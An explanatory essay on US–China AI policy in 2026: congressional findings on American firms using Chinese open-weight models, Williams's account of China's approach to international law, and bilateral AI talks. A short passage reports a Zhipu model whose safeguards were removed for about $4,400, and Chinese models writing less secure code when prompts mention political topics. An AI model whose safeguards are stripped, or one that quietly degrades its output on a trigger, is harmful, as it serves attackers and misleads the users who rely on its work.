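When the investigation began in April, Moolenaar warned that Chinese developers were "beholden to Chinese law" and could hand over data collected from American companies, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026). The November findings largely undercut that warning for models that companies run themselves. Airbnb uses customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day, but runs them on servers in the United States. The committees accept that this substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).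 Beijing can order Alibaba to hand over only the data Alibaba has, so the legal argument is much stronger when an American company sends its queries to a Chinese developer's own servers.

**Flaws in the product.** A developer could still build harmful behavior into a model before releasing it. *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, describes research cited by the chairmen in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics. As with the British findings about Huawei's software, the flaw matters whether or not anyone intended it, and testers can look for it. But the chairmen warn that ordinary evaluations may miss such differences.

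**Dangerous capabilities.** The chairmen say the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu can build complete cyberattack tools on its own. According to Bot Mutiny, the report says that removing most of the model's safeguards cost about $4,400 and cut its refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. This is a serious example of Williams's omni-use problem, but a poor argument against Airbnb using a Chinese model for its help desk, because an attacker can download the Zhipu model whatever Airbnb does. Chinese military tenders that call for DeepSeek and other models show that the technology has military uses, but they don't show a connection between the army and an American company running the same model family.

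**Economic policy and dependence.** The chairmen accuse Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of American models, and of using state support to charge low prices. Williams would probably group these complaints with theft and subsidies. They matter a great deal to American AI companies but do not put a DoorDash customer's data at risk. The stronger argument is about dependence. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that widespread use gives the party leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". That leverage doesn't require a secret order, so Williams's doubts about how far the party controls companies don't answer the argument.

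It is less clear how dependent American companies have become on Chinese models. DoorDash told investigators that replacing one Chinese model inside a larger system could take six months, but that it could drop most others almost immediately. A company can also keep running a model it has downloaded even if the developer changes the terms for later versions. Companies may find those later versions harder to give up, because the best American open-weight model ranked tenth in the comparison the committees used, behind six Chinese ones.

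*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), a news story for The Record, lists several of the report's 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight program and an "AI bill of materials" that would identify the models inside a product. A bill of materials for all AI products, rather than only Chinese ones, would suit Williams's preference for general rules. It would also have helped customers of the coding tool Cursor. Its maker, Anysphere, built its flagship model on one from China's Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only after an outside developer identified the original model.

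The chairmen also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The ban would depend on nationality, but Williams's approach allows narrow restrictions where general rules fail, and his treatment of 5G suggests that the case for them is strongest in systems such as power grids. The Trump administration has considered a lighter measure. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), which carries Reuters reporting, describes a plan to make companies publicly disclose their use of Chinese models. This would discourage use without forbidding it but, unlike a general bill of materials, would single out products by country of origin.

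## Williams on China and international law, and what it suggests for AI governance

In October 2020, the same month as *Beyond Huawei and TikTok*, Williams published *International Law with Chinese Characteristics*. He argues that law serves Beijing as a tool of policy, as a source of legitimacy and as part of how it defines its interests. The cases below are from cyberspace, which offers the cases closest to AI. They come from Williams's 2018 essay for the Hoover Institution rather than the 2020 paper, and matching them to the three roles is this reference's interpretation.

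### The three roles in cyberspace

Governments can use law as a tool to get something they want or to block something they fear. Since 2004 China has sent representatives to a UN group of government experts that negotiates norms for cyberspace. In 2015, Williams writes, China accepted a norm that states must not use proxies to commit wrongful acts online, but the text left unclear how to decide when a state is responsible. Two years later the talks collapsed, apparently because China and a few other countries rejected language on self-defense and on a victim's right to respond, which would have helped other states act on a breach.

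The September 2015 promise not to steal trade secrets for commercial gain is a better example of legitimacy. G20 leaders endorsed its wording two months later, and the United States and China reaffirmed it in October 2017. China could present itself as a responsible power while giving up little, because nobody had defined terms such as "commercial sectors".

The third role is more than tactical. The National Security Law defines security broadly enough to include the economy. An official who accepts that definition could pass stolen designs to a Chinese manufacturer and sincerely believe he was protecting the nation. The 2015 promise does not clearly forbid this.

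Williams is cautious about whether China kept that promise. American officials and security companies reported that theft had fallen. But in November 2017 US prosecutors charged three employees of Boyusec, a nominally private Chinese firm, with hacking Siemens, Moody's Analytics and the GPS developer Trimble. Analysts had linked Boyusec to China's Ministry of State Security. Williams concludes that Beijing was either breaking the agreement or exploiting its ambiguities. He adds that Americans were weakening the norm too, since Donald Trump had tweeted that economic security "IS national security".

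He finds the same problem in the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 restatement of the law on cyber operations by experts convened by a NATO-affiliated center. Under the manual, a state is responsible for private hackers if it has "effective control" of them, meaning it determines the course of a specific operation and can order it to stop. Giving them malware is not enough. Williams asks whether a Communist Party committee inside a private firm could have that kind of control, and what evidence would prove it. The security company FireEye had studied 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese interests, and often could not tell how much the government directed them.

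He therefore advised Washington to grade a state's responsibility along a spectrum instead of asking only whether it controlled an attack. He also wanted officials to use the US–China dialogue on law enforcement and cybersecurity to ask Chinese officials where they draw their lines, and to be ready to answer the same questions about American conduct. He thought talks could not replace deterrence, so he supported indictments as a signal and sanctions as a possible next step. But by December 2018 he and Jack Goldsmith were calling the indictment strategy a failure.

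### China's proposals for global AI governance

China's foreign ministry issued the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 and the Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025. The initiative supports talks within the UN on creating an international institution to govern AI. The plan also gives the UN the central role, and proposes building AI infrastructure around the world and a global platform for sharing data. Graham Webster, Williams's former colleague, called the plan's language "pretty fluffy" in an interview with Hendrix (2025), *Unpacking China's Global AI Governance Plan*. The plan commits China to nothing specific, and no other government signed it.

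Neither document is law, so Williams's three roles apply only loosely. The application here is this reference's own.

As tools, the proposals steer decisions toward the UN, where China is strong. Webster points out that China can veto action there as a permanent member of the Security Council. He overstates this a little, because the veto does not apply in the General Assembly, where China has to win votes like any other member. But a UN process would make it harder for the United States and a few allies to set the rules alone.

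The proposals also bring China legitimacy without requiring it to accept any limit on its own companies. The Action Plan came out three days after the Trump administration's AI plan, which had "winning the race" on its cover. In its plan, China wrote about inclusion and the needs of poorer countries, which could make it look like the more cooperative power.

The third role is visible in the vocabulary of Chinese AI policy. The Action Plan repeats a phrase common in Chinese regulation, that technology should be "secure and controllable", and Webster could not reconcile this with the plan's support for open-source AI. A separate Chinese safety framework from September 2025 lists threats to "ideological safety" among the risks of AI. So when Beijing offers to cooperate on AI safety, "safety" can include dangers to party rule as well as accidents and cyberattacks. Another government could agree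 to the same words but mean something much narrower, as may have happened with "commercial" theft in 2015.

Most governments use international proposals to gain influence and look good, so the first two roles show little that is specific to China, and the third is more informative.

MIRI, a California research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, offers a more hopeful reading in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The memo collects Chinese statements since 2017 in favor of coordination. In a July 2026 speech in Shanghai, for example, Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for a global framework based on consensus. The memo shows that Chinese leaders have raised the subject repeatedly, but it includes only encouraging statements, and none of them shows whether Beijing would accept a binding limit.

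### Whether the domestic rules are spreading

Beijing's diplomacy matters more to foreign companies if China's domestic rules spread abroad with it. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, describe three ways this could happen.

- **Technical standards.** Chinese authorities filed 505 proposals with the two main international standards bodies in 2025, by the Chinese government's count, and Chinese organizations tried to lead work on 285 standards.
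- **Regional agreements.** In September 2025 China and ASEAN, the bloc of Southeast Asian countries, announced plans for a shared network on AI safety. A center for AI cooperation with the BRICS group of emerging economies had opened that July.
- **Infrastructure.** Chinese state and private firms have invested or won contracts worth more than $22 billion in digital infrastructure across 106 countries since 2017. A ministry that buys Huawei equipment and takes advice from Chinese consultants might copy Chinese rules because it is convenient. Wong and Fedasiuk consider this route the most important.

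These figures measure China's effort and opportunity, but they don't show that anyone has adopted its rules. Wong and Fedasiuk concede that China may be submitting so many standards proposals partly for the sake of volume. They name no country that has copied China's algorithm filing or its controls on training data. Their closest examples are announcements of joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia and efforts to translate Chinese technical standards for use in Southeast Asia. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama go further in *China’s AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression* (*Lawfare*, 2025), treating the export of the Chinese model as already under way. The Jamestown Foundation claims only that China consistently promotes a state-centered idea of governance abroad, which is easier to support.

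There is better evidence that the rules' effects spread through the models themselves. Under the Chinese technical standard TC260-003, developers must sample 4,000 items from any body of training data and reject the source if more than 5% contain "illegal and negative" information. According to Wong and Fedasiuk, DeepSeek's models refuse to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square on 4 June 1989, and the political slant remains even when researchers run a copy themselves and remove the basic filters. Chinese content rules can therefore affect users in Jakarta or San Francisco, even though no legislature there passed them.

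So far, Beijing has offered other countries principles, standards and technology that overlap with its domestic rules. None of this evidence shows that it has asked them to enact the three CAC rules.

### Contest or engagement

Wong and Fedasiuk worry mainly about the effect on American companies. If a country adopted Chinese-style data audits and registries, Chinese products would already comply. An American developer would have to build a special version for that market, stay out, or censor its product and take the blame at home. They compare this with Google's experience in China. Google entered in 2006 with a self-censored search engine and left in 2010, and its employees protested when it considered returning in 2018. Censoring a chatbot is harder than censoring a list of links, because nobody can fully predict what a chatbot will write.

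The argument depends on adoption that has mostly not happened yet. Their other comparison, with Europe, also counts partly against their argument. Apple delayed several AI features there because of EU competition rules, which suggests that separate national rules burden American firms whether or not the rules come from Beijing. They also describe the 2023 Interim Measures as stricter than they are in the final text, which has companies file after launch rather than before.

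Brookings' *The US and its allies should engage with China on AI law* (2023) takes the other side, arguing that China had working rules while Western governments were still debating theirs, so Western regulators should ask Chinese officials what they had learned. Questions would include why China gave one agency so much power, why it exempted research, and why it made the company serving the public responsible for illegal output instead of the developer or the user. The commentary has no connection to Williams, except that Brookings also published work of his.

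The commentary acknowledges that meeting with the CAC could lend respectability to censorship, and that the agency's decisions may reflect party priorities instead of ordinary regulatory judgment. It therefore proposes also meeting with the science ministry, research institutes and universities. That would broaden the conversation but would not make CAC officials more candid about politically sensitive decisions.

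One of its examples describes the Chinese system as licensing, although the written rules describe registration. By October 2023 the CAC had authorized five companies, two established firms and three startups, to offer generative AI to the public. The practice was evidently closer to licensing than the text suggests, and a foreign regulator would learn more about it by talking to the people who run the system than by reading a translation of the rules.

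The two sides disagree more about the purpose of talking to China than about whether to do it. Wong and Fedasiuk also want Washington back in international forums, but to compete for influence there and to find common ground with countries such as Japan, Singapore and India. The case for learning from China depends only on China having a working system, which it has had for more than three years. Wong and Fedasiuk's case for contesting standards is sensible as a precaution, but to support their prediction of serious commercial harm, they need an example of at least one country that has adopted the Chinese rules and shut out an American product as a result.

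### The official dialogue of 2026

The first official US–China talks on AI, held in May 2024 under Joe Biden, produced no joint statement or project. That November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Trump administration at first showed little interest in restarting the talks. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced on 19 May that he and Xi had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails, but that setting them was "a little hard" while the two countries were competing.

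Supporters in both countries had plans for the US-China AI dialogue. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former American officials saw a chance to learn about China's progress and vulnerabilities. Xiao (2026) of Tsinghua University wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the two governments should start with emergency contact points and cooperation against criminals and terrorists. She also criticized her own government for not publishing an agenda, which left Washington to shape most of it.

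*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, was more ambitious. It proposed an "AI red phone", a shared definition of a genuine security threat, and talks on slowing development of the most advanced AI. Chinese state television had also called for distinguishing real threats from mere competition. But on 8 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side, ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

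The first session took place in September as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). This was a change from 2024, when diplomats and White House security officials were in charge. After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced another round for November and a communication channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs from the summit as a whole, though analysts thought its new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

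In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

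Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The clearest result came the next day, when Bessent announced an agreement on military AI, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. The agreement appears to go well beyond the nuclear statement of 2024, but Bessent described it in two ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". A drone choosing a single target would fall under the first version but perhaps not the second.

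Williams's essay on cyberspace suggests why such wording matters, though this comparison is again the report's own. The 2015 promise left "commercial" theft undefined, and each side could later claim to have kept it. The new channel has the same weakness until the two governments agree on what counts as a serious incident. It also faces the problem Williams describes of separating company from state, because private companies run most of the models that might fail. If a Chinese company's AI agent broke into an American network, Beijing could use the channel to call it an accident, and Washington would have to decide whether to believe that. A quick message would still be better than silence, especially if the company's technical staff could support it with logs.

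Competition continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centers. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
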